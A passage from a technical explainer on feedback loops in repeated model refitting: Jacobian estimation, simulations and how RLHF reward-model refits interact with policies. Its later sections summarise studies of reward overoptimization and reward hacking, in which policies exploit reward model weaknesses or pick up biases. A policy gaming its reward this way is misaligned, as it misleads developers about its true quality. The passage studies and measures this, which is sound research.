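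2. It moves the data. F is the integral of ∇ℓ(z; G(θ)) p(z; θ) over z, where p is the density of D(θ). The derivative of p is p times the derivative of log p, which is the distributional score s. This contributes E[∇ℓ(Z; G(θ)) s(Z)ᵀ].

Setting the sum to zero and solving for ∇G gives the formula introduced earlier:

∇G(θ) = −H⁻¹ E[∇ℓ(Z; G(θ)) s(Z)ᵀ].

Strong convexity guarantees that H has an inverse. In the worked example, as shown earlier, the Jacobian is simply ε.

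Zhang, Hou and Zhang (2026), in *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction*, derive the same Jacobian for several learners whose models jointly influence the data. They also prove that, in large samples, no regular estimator of the models along the refitting path is more precise than repeated refitting. This result does not cover estimates of the Jacobian.

Many developers take a gradient step each round instead of refitting completely. Gao and colleagues show that the derivative of this update is the identity matrix minus the learning rate times H + E[∇ℓ sᵀ], now evaluated at the deployed model. For the bank, with a learning rate of 0.5, the derivative is 1 − 0.5(1 − ε). This equals 0.9 at ε = 0.8 and 1.1 at ε = 1.2, so small steps do not stop runaway feedback. They can prevent overshooting, however. If each extra dollar of forecast reduced the average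 loss by 1.50 dollars (ε = −1.5), complete refits would swing further from the stable point each round, but the derivative of the gradient update would be −0.25.

### When the score is unknown

The bank can compute H and the loss gradients from its log. The score is harder to compute because it describes how the density of the data would change under a different model. Gao and colleagues fit a second model, m(z, θ), to approximate it.

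Ideally, m would minimize the average squared difference between itself and the true score. Expanding the square gives three terms. The square of the true score doesn't depend on m, so the analyst can drop it, and the average of m² comes from the log. That leaves the average product of m and the unknown score. For a single parameter, the product rule gives

E[s·m] = (d/dθ) E[m(Z, θ)] − E[∂m/∂θ].

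The average of m changes with θ both because the data shift and because m itself takes θ as an input. Subtracting the second effect leaves the first, which is the missing term. With several parameters, the analyst computes this difference for each one and adds up the results.

Estimating the first derivative on the right requires data from a model other than the current one. The bank therefore also deploys slightly changed models, each with one parameter raised by a small step η. It then divides the change in the average of m by η.

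Suppose the bank's score model is a straight line in z, and the average loss rises by Δ when the forecast rises by η. The fitted score is then (Δ/η)(z − mean)/σ², and the formula gives a Jacobian of Δ/η, which is the difference between the average losses under the two forecasts, divided by η.

An analyst can always skip the score model, because the change in the average loss gradient at a fixed candidate, divided by η, directly estimates one column of E[∇ℓ sᵀ]. A score model helps when the analyst knows something about how people respond. In the simulated lending market of Gao and colleagues, interest rates change who borrows but not how likely a borrower with a given risk score is to default. A score model that uses only the risk score therefore avoids the random noise in defaults. In their strong-feedback setting, a direct comparison based on 100,000 borrowers per deployment would have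 a standard error of about 0.13. Using only the risk score would reduce the perturbed deployments' contribution to the standard error to about 0.03. But if higher rates also caused defaults, as in the original bank example, this model would miss that part of the feedback.

### Choosing the step

Let n be the number of observations from the current model and k the number from each changed model. Gao and colleagues prove that the squared error of the estimated Jacobian is at most of the order of

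1/√n + 1/(η√min(n, k)) + η + a.

The first term is sampling error in the current batch. The second is sampling error in the comparison between deployments, and dividing by a small η magnifies it. The third is the bias from replacing a derivative with a difference over a finite step. The quantity a is the error left by imperfect minimization when fitting the score model.

A smaller step reduces the bias but increases the noise. If n and k are equal, the two terms balance when η is proportional to n^(−1/4). The squared error is then of order n^(−1/4) and the error itself of order n^(−1/8), so halving the guaranteed error takes 256 times as much data.

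This guarantee can be very pessimistic. In one test, Gao and colleagues held the step at 0.01 and increased the sample from each deployment from 1,000 to 10,000 and then 100,000. The typical error of the fitted score fell from 3.57 to 1.12 and then 0.36, close to the usual square-root rate. However, the score model in this test contained the true score as a special case, as the theorem also assumes.

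They also tried a polynomial of degree 12, which did not contain it. Its errors were 16.7, 5.0 and 2.4, compared with 14.3 for a model that assumed no response. With 1,000 observations, the polynomial had the larger error but gave much better confidence intervals. Its 95 percent intervals contained the ideal model for that round in 93.7 percent of runs, against 88.8 percent for the model that assumed no response. This is probably because the Jacobian depends only on the part of the score that varies with the loss gradient, and a polynomial can capture that part while getting the rest wrong.

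The polynomial's coverage stayed below 95 percent even with more data, mostly because of the step size. In this market, the share of high-risk borrowers follows a steep S-shaped curve, 0.8/(1 + e^(−80(θ − 0.05))). Near the stable point, a forward step of 0.01 underestimates the curve's slope by about 14 percent. That bias alone would reduce coverage to about 93.5 percent, close to the 93.2 percent measured with the largest sample. A step of 0.001 would reduce the bias to about 1 percent but multiply the noise by ten.

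### One deployment per parameter

Each estimate needs one deployment for every parameter, plus the current one, so a neural network with a million parameters would need a million and one. Fitting a linear shift takes the same number, but here the bank needs a new set of deployments whenever the model has moved far enough for the Jacobian to change.

Running the deployments one after another is slow, and any drift in the meantime distorts the estimated slope. In a preliminary version of the method, published under the same main title, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) suggest trying slightly different prices in different local markets. This avoids the delay but has the weaknesses of the regional experiments described earlier. They note that policies typically have few parameters, which is true of tax rates and credit cutoffs but not of most modern machine learning models.

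Each deployment also needs a lot of data. For a model with one parameter, Gao and colleagues used 40,000 extra observations per estimate in their weak-feedback setting and 200,000 in their strong-feedback setting. Both figures are twenty times the number of observations used to refit the model.

Neither version tested the perturbation method on more than two parameters. Li and colleagues used a simulated regression with two parameters and a sensitivity of about 0.02. They fitted a Gaussian score model and a small neural network, and took a training loss below 0.05 as a sign of near-perfect approximation. But the true score in that setting is so small that a model that predicts no response would have a mean squared error of only about 0.002, so a loss below 0.05 does not show that either model had learned the response.

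### Four simulations

Gao and colleagues ran each of their four simulations 10,000 times and compared the estimated Jacobian with the true one, which they could calculate because they had built the simulators. The table gives the average norm of the true Jacobian and the typical error of the estimate, measured as the norm of the difference between the two matrices. They separately derived an upper limit on the Jacobian's norm at any model, shown in the last column.

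| Simulation | Parameters | Score | True norm | Typical error | Limit for all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending, weak feedback | 1 | fitted | 0.0079 | 0.0061 | 0.183 |
| Lending, strong feedback | 1 | fitted, true form supplied | 0.572 | 0.033 | 0.633 |
| Education | 4 | known | 0.131 | 0.044 | 0.76 |
| Language-model router | 5 | known | 0.066 | 0.011 | 0.852 |

With weak feedback, the typical error (0.0061) was more than three quarters of the true value (0.0079), only slightly better than assuming that the Jacobian was zero. This hardly matters for a convergence warning, because both numbers are far below 1.

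The result for strong feedback looks much better, but the score model was a constant plus a multiple of the exact score, so the fit only had to find those two numbers. Because the exact score averages zero under the model it describes, the comparison between deployments contributes nothing to the fit in expectation, and the correct multiple follows from the mathematical form of the score. Gao and colleagues describe this model as informed by an oracle and use it to isolate the effect of inherited error. The typical error of 0.033 is therefore little evidence of how well a bank could learn an unknown response.

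The education simulation generates student outcomes with a neural network fitted to 10,391 records about growth-mindset interventions, which encourage students to believe they can develop their abilities. A separate model predicts whether a student will reach a certain level of achievement, and students with lower predictions are more likely to get the intervention. The intervention affects their achievement, which becomes data for the model's next refit. Because the experimenters wrote the rule that assigns interventions, they knew the score exactly and needed no perturbed deployments. The estimate still had a typical error of about a third of the true norm, because it averages the product of the score and the loss gradient over only 2,000 students.

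### Inherited error

The Jacobian also determines how much of one round's sampling error reaches the next. If V is the covariance of the current model's error (scaled by the sample size) and Σ is the contribution of fresh sampling error, the next covariance is

∇G V ∇Gᵀ + Σ.

With one parameter and a constant Jacobian g, the variance approaches Σ/(1 − g²). At g = 0.572, the correct confidence interval is about 22 percent wider than one that ignores earlier rounds. At 0.9 it would be 2.3 times as wide, and at 0.99 about seven times.

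In the lending simulation with strong feedback, 95 percent intervals that ignored inherited error contained that round's ideal model in 88.8 percent of runs. Including the inherited error raised this coverage to 94.7 percent. It also raised coverage of the stable point from 92.1 to 96.6 percent. Coverage is higher for the stable point because Gao and colleagues widen those intervals to allow for the remaining distance between the current model and the stable point. Fitting the model once and treating the result as the stable point would have given 4.4 percent coverage.

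In the other three simulations, including inherited error changed coverage of the stable point by less than 0.2 percentage points. Their Jacobians were 0.13 or less, so almost none of the variance carried over.

### A router that produces its own labels

The last simulation is the closest to language model training. It uses Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model with frozen weights, to answer 19,254 questions from GSM8K, a benchmark of mathematical word problems, and CommonsenseQA, a benchmark of everyday knowledge. In fast mode, the model answers directly. In slow mode, it reasons before answering GSM8K questions and takes the most common of five direct answers to CommonsenseQA questions. A router, which is a logistic model with five parameters, chooses between the modes.

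The router's training data come from a best-of-five procedure:

1. For each sampled question, the router chooses a mode five times, independently. The probability of slow mode is 0.8 times the router's output plus 0.1, so neither mode ever has less than a 10 percent chance.
2. Each choice leads to a random draw from ten stored responses in that mode.
3. Every response scores 1 if it is correct and 0 if not, minus 0.1 per 1,000 tokens generated.
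4. The mode that produced the best response becomes the label. The example counts for more when the best fast and best slow responses are further apart, and for nothing if only one mode was drawn.

The experimenters then refit the router to 10,000 such examples and repeat the process. Feedback arises because a router that favors slow mode produces more slow candidates, so the best candidate is more likely to be a slow one. Even if the two modes were equally good, the one with more candidates would produce the best candidate more often.

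The score is known because the router affects the data only through its five choices, whose probabilities the system sets itself. If the probability of slow mode is π and c of the five choices are slow, the score is

(c − 5π) / (π(1 − π)) × ∇π,

where ∇π is the gradient of π with respect to the router's parameters. The experimenters can therefore estimate the Jacobian from the ordinary training batch, with no extra deployments. A language model trained with RLHF likewise assigns known probabilities to its own responses.

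The true norm was 0.066, so a refit near the stable point removes more than 90 percent of a small deviation. The router changed little. The average probability of slow mode rose from 50 to 53 percent overall and to 56 percent on mathematical problems, and the average score per response rose from 0.483 to 0.500.

The feedback is this weak partly because the router's loss penalizes large parameters. The penalty increases H but does not affect the expected product in the formula, because its gradient is the same for every data point and the score averages zero. A weaker penalty would therefore give a larger Jacobian for the same data and fitted router. The questions and stored responses also stayed fixed, and no person reacted to the router. The experiment shows that an estimate takes little compute when a system generates the feedback itself, but it provides no evidence about how strongly users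 would respond.

### Local estimates and global limits

Gao and colleagues point out that their estimates describe sensitivity only at the models actually deployed. They establish separately that refitting contracts everywhere.

A local estimate can be misleading, and the lending simulation with strong feedback is an extreme case. The Jacobian is practically zero at θ = 1, where refitting starts, but 0.57 near the stable point, θ ≈ 0.057.

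Gao and colleagues obtained the limit of 0.633 by bounding the derivative of G over all values of θ, using the formula for the borrowers' response that they had written into the simulator. The usual bound through ε would not have helped here either, because bounding ε as they did for weak feedback gives ρ ≈ 14.7, even though refitting converges quickly.

They also need the global limit for their confidence regions around the stable point, because it bounds the distance that refitting still has to cover. For the router, they waited 55 rounds, until the limit of 0.852 guaranteed that this distance was below 0.001. Four rounds would have been enough at the local rate of 0.066, but a local estimate cannot guarantee that this rate applied from the starting point onward.

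### Searching for the largest singular value

A monitor may need only the Jacobian's norm (its largest singular value), which is enough to determine whether every small change shrinks in the next refit. It may be possible to find the norm with fewer deployments than there are parameters. Neither version of the method attempts this, so the following is derived from general results about matrices.

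Changing the deployed model by η times a direction v of length 1, refitting, and dividing the change in the refitted model by η gives approximately ∇G v. One extra deployment thus measures the Jacobian's effect on any chosen direction. The standard way to find the largest singular value, power iteration, also needs products with the transpose of the matrix, which deployments do not supply. Bresch, Lorenz and colleagues (2024), in *Matrix-free stochastic calculation of operator norms without using adjoints*, developed a method for this situation. It works as follows:

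1. Start with a direction v and measure ∇G v.
2. Choose a random direction x at right angles to v and measure ∇G x.
3. Calculate which combination of v and x the Jacobian lengthens most, make it the new v, and repeat from step 2.

The third step needs no new deployment, since the effect on a combination can be calculated from the two measured effects. Bresch and colleagues prove that, when the measurements are exact, the estimate almost surely rises to the largest singular value and is a lower bound until it gets there. With noisy measurements it could be too high, because the method selects directions that appear to have large effects.

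The savings are small if feedback is concentrated in one unknown direction. With 10,000 parameters, a random direction has a component of about 1 percent along it, so the first deployment would typically reveal about 1 percent of the norm. Finding half of the norm would take more than 2,500 deployments, a quarter of the number of parameters. Bresch and colleagues also cite a proof that approximating the norm of a matrix from a linear summary requires a summary almost as large as the matrix.

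Another form of power iteration avoids the transpose but finds the spectral radius, which determines whether refitting converges close to a stable point. The bank deploys a small change, uses the resulting change in the refitted model as its next direction, rescales it to length η, and repeats. Ordinary refitting does the same without the rescaling, so its steps eventually become too small to distinguish from the noise. The number of deployments does not have to grow with the number of parameters, but it can still be large. In the earlier example with two forecasts, the true spectral radius is 0.5, but starting with a change in the household forecast gives an estimate of 2.06 after one step and still 0.56 after ten. Sampling noise is also a greater problem in large models. If 10,000 refitted parameters have independent errors of equal size, the combined error is 100 times as large as the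 error in one parameter and can easily hide the direction the bank is trying to follow.

A known score removes the main obstacle to finding the norm. The product of the transposed Jacobian with any vector w is

−E[s(Z) ∇ℓ(Z; G(θ))ᵀ H⁻¹w],

which an analyst can estimate by averaging over the existing log. Ordinary power iteration then needs no extra deployments and never has to store the full matrix. An approximate score is less safe. Bresch and colleagues give an example in which a computer rotates a small image by 45 degrees. Using the reverse rotation in place of the exact transpose gave a norm of 1.00, when the true value was at least 1.17. A monitor that relied on a poorly fitted score could make a similar error and report a value below 1 when the true norm was above it.

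## What responds to an update in RLHF, and what can be computed

As with the language-model router, developers can calculate part of the distribution map in RLHF, because the policy assigns known probabilities to its own responses. No formula gives the probabilities of people's judgments of those responses or of the prompts users send.

### Two loops

In RLHF's inner loop, the policy trains against a fixed reward model. The policy's training data keep changing, but the objective stays the same and nobody outside the system reacts. This loop can still end in overoptimization, even though the reward model is never refit.

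The outer loop refits the reward model to judgments of the updated policy's responses, as in the rounds of training that *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) describes. The convergence theorem concerns this outer loop, because refitting the reward model is a case of repeated risk minimization.

In this section, θ stands for the reward model's parameters and w for the policy's weights. D(θ) is the distribution of preference data that developers get by training a policy against reward model θ and collecting judgments on the policy's responses. G(θ) is the reward model that best fits those data.

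The distribution map takes only the current reward model as input, so it fits only pipelines in which the policy doesn't also depend on earlier reward models. This condition holds if developers restart policy training from the same fine-tuned model each round. If they continue from the last policy, the new policy's responses also depend on earlier reward models. The method in *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) updates the policy twice for each reward model update. It trains the reward model on comparisons between the new policy's responses and the old one's, so the reward model's training data depend on two policies at once.

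### Prompts, responses and judgments

One data point z consists of a prompt x, two responses y and y′, and a judgment j of which is better. Its density is a product:

p(z; θ) = p(x; θ) × π(y | x; θ) π(y′ | x; θ) × p(j | x, y, y′; θ).

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the distributional score is the sum of three parts, one each for prompts, responses and judgments. The Jacobian formula of Gao and colleagues is linear in the score, so the Jacobian is the sum of three corresponding matrices. A developer who calculates only the matrix for responses cannot assume that the total is similar, because the other two could reinforce it or cancel it.

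| Part of the map | What can respond | How much developers can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | what the policy writes | known for a given policy; how training changes the policy takes a theory or another training run |
| Judgments | which response annotators prefer | measurable by showing the same pairs to different annotators |
| Prompts | what users ask, and how they reply | measurable with live users; unknown before release |

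Theoretical work on RLHF often assumes that an update changes only the model's responses. Gauthier and colleagues, for example, assume a fixed distribution of prompts and a fixed probability that people prefer one given response to another.

### The score of the responses

A language model generates text one token at a time and computes each token's probability. The logarithms of these probabilities add up to log π(y | x). Standard training software can differentiate this sum with respect to the policy's weights, which gives the policy's score for every response it writes.

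Gauthier and colleagues use this score to derive how the refitted reward model depends on the policy:

dG/dw = E[I(z) (∇_w log π(y | x))ᵀ], where I(z) = −H⁻¹∇ℓ(z; G).

I(z) is the influence function, the rate at which the fitted reward model changes when data point z gets slightly more weight. H is again the average matrix of second derivatives of the loss. This is Gao and colleagues' formula with the policy's weights as the deployed parameters. It assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that this is not generally true of large neural networks.

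This derivative covers only half of the outer loop. It predicts how the refit would change if someone slightly changed the policy's weights. But developers change the reward model, and training then changes the policy, so the full loop also requires the derivative of the trained policy with respect to the reward model.

Theory supplies this half for an ideal policy. If training maximized the average reward minus τ times the KL divergence exactly, the result would be

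π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/τ) / Z(x),

where π_ref is the reference model, r is the reward and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The logarithm has three terms. The first, log π_ref, does not depend on the reward model. The second is r/τ, with gradient ∇r/τ. The third is −log Z(x), and differentiating it gives minus the policy's average of ∇r, divided by τ. The score in the reward parameters is therefore

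s(x, y) = (∇r(x, y) − average of ∇r over the policy's responses to x) / τ.

When both responses in a pair come from the same policy, their scores add. The formula needs only the reward model and samples from the policy, so under this assumption developers could estimate the responses' part of the Jacobian from an ordinary batch of preference data.

Real training only approximates the ideal policy, and the approximation is doubtful when τ is small. One experiment described below used τ = 0.0001. At that value, if two responses start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.001, the ideal policy makes the higher-scoring one about 22,000 times as likely as the other. It would put nearly all its probability on the highest-scoring response to each prompt, and a few thousand training steps are unlikely to find that response.

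Measuring the real effect requires changing the reward model slightly and retraining the policy. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) reports such an experiment with a 72-billion-parameter vision-language model. Two training runs used the same data and the same reward models for general tasks and human values, but slightly different reward models for safety. The trained models performed quite differently on a range of safety and values benchmarks. Removing about 200 ambiguous prompts from the training data also had a large effect.

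Xu does not quantify the change to the safety reward model, so the experiment does not give a rate. Some of the difference may also be chance, since Xu notes that noise in RL training commonly makes results vary from run to run. To measure how much two policies differ by chance, developers would need to repeat the training with an unchanged reward model, as with the bank's same-model baseline.

### A policy that saturates

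Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, equally likely under the reference model, and τ = 0.1. Let g be the gap between their rewards. The ideal policy gives the preferred response a probability of

p = 1/(1 + e^(−g/τ)),

which changes by p(1 − p)/τ per unit of g.

| Reward gap | Probability of preferred response | Change per unit of gap | KL divergence from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
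| 0.1 | 0.73 | 1.97 | 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 1.05 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.993 | 0.066 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.99995 | 0.00045 | 0.69 |

At a gap of 1, the policy is saturated. It almost always gives the preferred response, and small changes in the reward barely affect it. If a refit then lowers the gap to 0.1, extrapolating from the slope at a gap of 1 gives a fall of 0.0004 in the probability of the preferred response, but the actual fall is 0.27. The slope at a saturated policy doesn't show how steep the response is at smaller gaps, much as a lender who experimented only at θ = 5 would have missed most of the borrowers' response.

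A bound that holds everywhere has the opposite weakness, since it can be far too high. Xu proves one for policies trained with an entropy bonus, which is equivalent to a KL penalty towards a reference that gives all responses equal probability. If each whole response counts as one action and no reward changes by more than c, no response's probability can change by more than c/(2τ). In the example, a small change in the gap requires changing each reward by only half as much, so the bound is 2.5 per unit of gap. This equals the true rate of change at a gap of 0 but is about 5,500 times too high at a gap of 1.

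The steepest slope in the example is 1/(4τ), which grows without limit as τ approaches 0. With no penalty, the best policy switches completely from one response to the other as soon as the other's reward is higher. Xu argues that such near-ties are common in language, where many responses can be about equally good.

### Feedback through the reward model's errors

A large change in the policy does not necessarily change the refitted reward model. The usual loss for preference data, called the Bradley-Terry loss, has this average gradient for a given pair of responses:

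(predicted probability that people prefer y − true probability) × gradient of the reward gap.

If the reward model predicts people's preferences correctly for every pair, this is zero for every pair, so it does not matter which pairs the policy produces. Ignoring any penalty on the parameters, the responses' part of the Jacobian is then zero, however small τ is. In the two-response example, the refit recovers the same reward gap whether the policy produces one response slightly more often than the other or much more often, as long as enough of the data contain both responses.

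The responses therefore create feedback only through errors in the reward model. This fits small simulations by Gauthier and colleagues, in which standard iterative RLHF was particularly likely to go wrong when the reward model was too simple to represent what people wanted. Annotators' judgments can create feedback even without such errors, because a perfect reward model will change if deployment changes which responses annotators prefer.

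A made-up example shows how a simple reward model can prevent repeated refitting from settling. Each prompt has three possible answers, one, two or three paragraphs long, and the reference model assigns them equal probability. Annotators value two paragraphs one unit above either alternative, and they report how much better one answer is than another. The reward model can only add a bonus of θ per paragraph. If θ is positive, the ideal policy mostly writes two or three paragraphs. Annotators prefer the shorter of these, so refitting makes θ negative. The policy then mostly writes one or two paragraphs, annotators prefer the longer, and refitting makes θ positive again.

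Fitting θ by least squares to the reported differences gives

G(θ) = −sinh(θ/τ) / (2 + cosh(θ/τ)),

where sinh(u) = (eᵘ − e⁻ᵘ)/2 and cosh(u) = (eᵘ + e⁻ᵘ)/2. The stable point is θ = 0, where the slope of G is −1/(3τ). Refitting settles from any starting point if τ is above one third. With τ = 0.1, the slope is −3.3, and the result depends on which data the developers keep.

| Round | θ, refitted to the newest data only | θ, refitted to all data so far |
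|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | −0.17 | −0.17 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.03 |
| 3 | −0.98 | −0.03 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

With only the newest data, θ keeps alternating between about 1 and −1. The slope of G at both values is only about −0.002, so a local estimate would look safe throughout the cycle. With all the data, each new batch is a smaller share of it, and θ settles near 0. A reward model with a separate score for each length would find the right scores in one round.

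These figures assume unlimited data. At θ = 1, only about one pair in 11,000 contains answers of different lengths, so with 10,000 pairs per round, the result of a real refit to the newest data would depend almost entirely on chance.

### Experiments with repeated refits

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of the outer loop with small open models. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the reward models had 70 million. A fixed reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human annotators, so they could compare the score the policy was trained on with the "true" score. In each round, they collected preferences on 1,000 instructions and then trained the policy for 6,000 steps with τ = 0.0001. They ran nearly every setup with eight random seeds.

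In the first round, the true score collapsed below zero once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point exceeded about 200. By the fourth round, the true score stayed positive even at high divergences when each round's policy started from the original fine-tuned model. The gap between the two scores narrowed from round to round, though most methods improved little after the third round and some overoptimization remained.

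Training each reward model on all the preferences collected so far worked better than using only the latest ones or a sample of fixed size. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the larger training sets, which earlier research had found to reduce overoptimization. Keeping old data also slows the loop, as in the example with three lengths. By the fourth round, new judgments make up only a quarter of the training set, so a reward model that has almost stopped changing is weaker evidence of stability than it seems.

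The results also depended on which model each round started from. When each round continued from the last policy and used a fixed-size sample of the preferences, the average true score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. When each round restarted from the original model with the same kind of data, the score improved every round. The distribution map describes the version with restarts, in which a bad round can affect later policies only through the data.

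Refitting the reward model can also take several rounds to visibly slow the growth of an unwanted bias. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes five rounds in which the policy learned such a bias from its preference data. In each round, GPT-4.1 ranked four responses to each of 2,560 new prompts. The reward model was then refitted to all the data, old and new, and the policy was trained again from the original model. The bias grew about as fast in the second and third rounds as in the first, and more slowly in the fourth. The fifth round suppressed much of the growth, but the responses' overall quality then improved less.

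Gauthier and colleagues ran a longer experiment of 500 iterations, using a policy based on Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model. They trained only the last layer of the reward model, and a fixed copy of Llama supplied the preferences. In each iteration the policy wrote eight responses, and standard RLHF trained it on the one with the highest reward. Their alternative adjusted this choice to account for each response's effect on the next reward model. Another language model compared the policies' answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness. Excluding ties, the policy trained with the adjustment won 63 percent of comparisons when the adjustment used the true simulated preferences and 55 percent when it used the change between two successive reward models.

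This result doesn't show how strong the feedback was. To make the calculation feasible, Gauthier and colleagues replaced H with the identity matrix and considered only each response's effect on its own reward. The version that won 63 percent of comparisons penalizes responses that the reward model overrates, which should help even if nobody refits the reward model.

### Refits in a live product

All these experiments used fixed collections of prompts and simulated annotators, so only the policy's responses could change. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the prompts and the annotators' judgments could change too. Meta developed 15 versions of a chat model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, retraining the reward models on conversations with recent versions. The table gives the percentage of annotators' choices that four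 successive reward models predicted correctly in four batches of data from 2024. Guessing would score 50 percent.

| Reward model trained on data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 57.5 |
| October | 71.5 | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.5 |
| November | 73.2 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 61.9 |
| December | 74.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 74.2 |

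Each reward model was much less accurate on the next batch than on data from the batches it had trained on. When annotators chatted with the model themselves, accuracy on the next batch was only 50 to 55 percent. Retraining restored accuracy on the new batch without reducing it on older ones.

The drop shows that the new data differed from the old data in ways that affected the reward model's performance, but deployment may not have been the cause. The policy, the users and the prompts all changed between batches, and Meta also added image generation during this period. Nie and colleagues kept the annotation guidelines mostly constant, so a change in instructions is a less likely explanation. The September model did about equally badly on the next three batches, so the differences do not look like a steady drift away from the original data.

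### How users respond

Nie and colleagues also tested whether recent prompts matter. They trained two copies of the same model, one on prompts from conversations with the latest model and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. In a test with randomly assigned users, training on the recent prompts increased the depth of engagement by 10.6 percent and its breadth by 1.6 percent. The recent prompts differed from the older ones partly because each prompt included the chat model's own earlier replies, and users may also have changed what they wrote.

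In a long conversation, the policy's earlier replies become part of the prompt. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) studies training in which the policy gives up to four replies to a simulated patient and the reward model scores each one in context. Many replies began with "Okay", so the conversation history given to the reward model contained this opening too. The policy exploited the same weaknesses as in training on single replies.

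The clearest evidence that people adapt their prompts comes from image generators. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 1,893 people to different models and asked them to reproduce a target image in at least ten attempts. Those using DALL-E 3 came closer to the target than those using the older DALL-E 2. Running the DALL-E 2 users' prompts through DALL-E 3 produced 51 percent of the improvement, and the rest came from people writing different prompts for the better model. Participants adapted within a 25-minute session, without knowing which model they had.

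Developers of a chat model could replay prompts in the same way, but the 49 percent due to adaptation is a share of an improvement in image quality between two very different models, so it cannot be used to estimate how far prompts would move after a small update. Developers could measure that with a randomized test, giving the old and new policies to different users and comparing the prompts they write. Nie and colleagues already assign users at random for a week to compare engagement, though a week is too short to observe slow changes in habits.

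In performative reinforcement learning, a policy can change both the rewards and the transitions, meaning what happens after each action. In a conversation, the transitions include the user's next message. Earlier methods repeatedly retrain the policy for the environment that the previous policy produced. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the resulting stable policy can be suboptimal. The convergence of these methods also depends on limits on how sensitive the rewards and transitions are to changes in the policy. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, describes these limits as hard to verify.

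Mandal avoids these limits by choosing at random among several policies, as Farina and Perdomo do for predictions. Such a mixture can always reach local stability, a first-order condition that rules out only small improvements. Global stability means that no other policy would do better in the environments the mixture creates, and it can be impossible if the transitions respond. Mandal guarantees it only up to a shortfall that depends on how much the transitions can vary. The shortfall disappears if only the rewards respond, so for this kind of guarantee, users' reactions within a conversation are a bigger obstacle than a changing reward model. The algorithms need a separate table entry for each possible situation, which is impractical for a language model.

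### How annotators respond

Annotators' judgments are less stable than the usual theory assumes. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two RLHF datasets and found that inconsistent answers leaned in particular directions instead of averaging out. Excluding the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's harmfulness verdict for 18.6 percent of prompts. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that judgments can also depend on the interface used to collect them. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether changes in annotators' state as they work could also distort their answers.

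None of this is a performative effect unless it depends on the deployed model. It could depend on the model if, for instance, a new policy's longer responses tired annotators and made them less careful. To find out, developers could randomly assign annotators to work with the old or the new policy for a week, then ask both groups to judge the same set of old responses. Both groups would work at the same time, so outside events would affect both. With 1,000 independent judgments per group, the difference in how often the groups prefer a given kind of response would have a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

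Noise in the judgments can also hide a real change in the reward model. Nie and colleagues trained a reward model on preferences about engaging conversation and tested it on pairs that three annotators had judged. Training raised its accuracy from 67 to 71 percent on pairs where all three agreed, but only from 59 to 60 percent when the test used one randomly chosen annotator's answer.

### What the usual diagnostics measure

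Of the quantities developers already track during RLHF, the most common is the KL divergence from the reference model. It measures how far the policy has moved, but not how far it would move if the reward model changed again. In the two-response example, the divergence is zero where the policy is most sensitive and almost at its maximum where the policy hardly responds. A low divergence may also just result from a strong KL penalty, which *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes as limiting exploration during training.

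Another common measure compares the reward model's score with a more trustworthy one. Gao, Schulman and Hilton made this comparison standard in 2022, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model to stand in for human judgment and plotted both scores against the policy's distance from its starting point. The score used to train the policy kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. Their curves describe the inner loop, since the reward model stays fixed. A gap between the scores shows that the reward model is wrong about the current responses. Feedback through the responses requires such an error, but the error does not determine how strong the feedback is. If the reward model overrated every response equally, the gap could be large without affecting any comparison between responses, so the refit would be the same.

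Averages can also miss errors on the highest-scoring responses, which influence training most. Wolf and colleagues therefore compare the whole distributions of the two scores, using the maximum mean discrepancy. In every round, this discrepancy eventually rose as the policy moved further from its starting point, and it rose fastest in the first round. It detects errors that the average gap misses, but it still measures how wrong the reward model is and doesn't show how the next reward model would change.

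As a warning sign in production, Nie and colleagues track how often their reward models score a new policy's responses above the previous policy's. For version 12, the reward model trained on user traffic scored the new responses higher 70.7 percent of the time, but the one trained on internal traffic did so only 43.7 percent of the time. After release, engagement depth fell by 2.9 percent. The team now aims for about 60 percent and treats anything above 65 percent as a danger sign. This rule limits how far one round of training exploits the reward model, but a policy could satisfy it every round while the refits went back and forth.

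A measure of change from one update to the next seems closer to a sensitivity. In 2022, Schaul and colleagues described "policy churn" in game-playing systems, whose preferred action changed in a large share of situations after a few training updates. But churn includes random changes from training, and it is not divided by the size of a change in the reward. The difference between two successive reward models, which Gauthier and colleagues use in their adjustment, also combines the effect of the new policy's responses with sampling error and any change in the annotators. To separate these effects, developers would have to train policies against two reward models that differ by a known amount, collect judgments on both policies' responses at the same time, and refit a reward model to each set.

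## Could the estimate warn that RLHF refitting will not settle?

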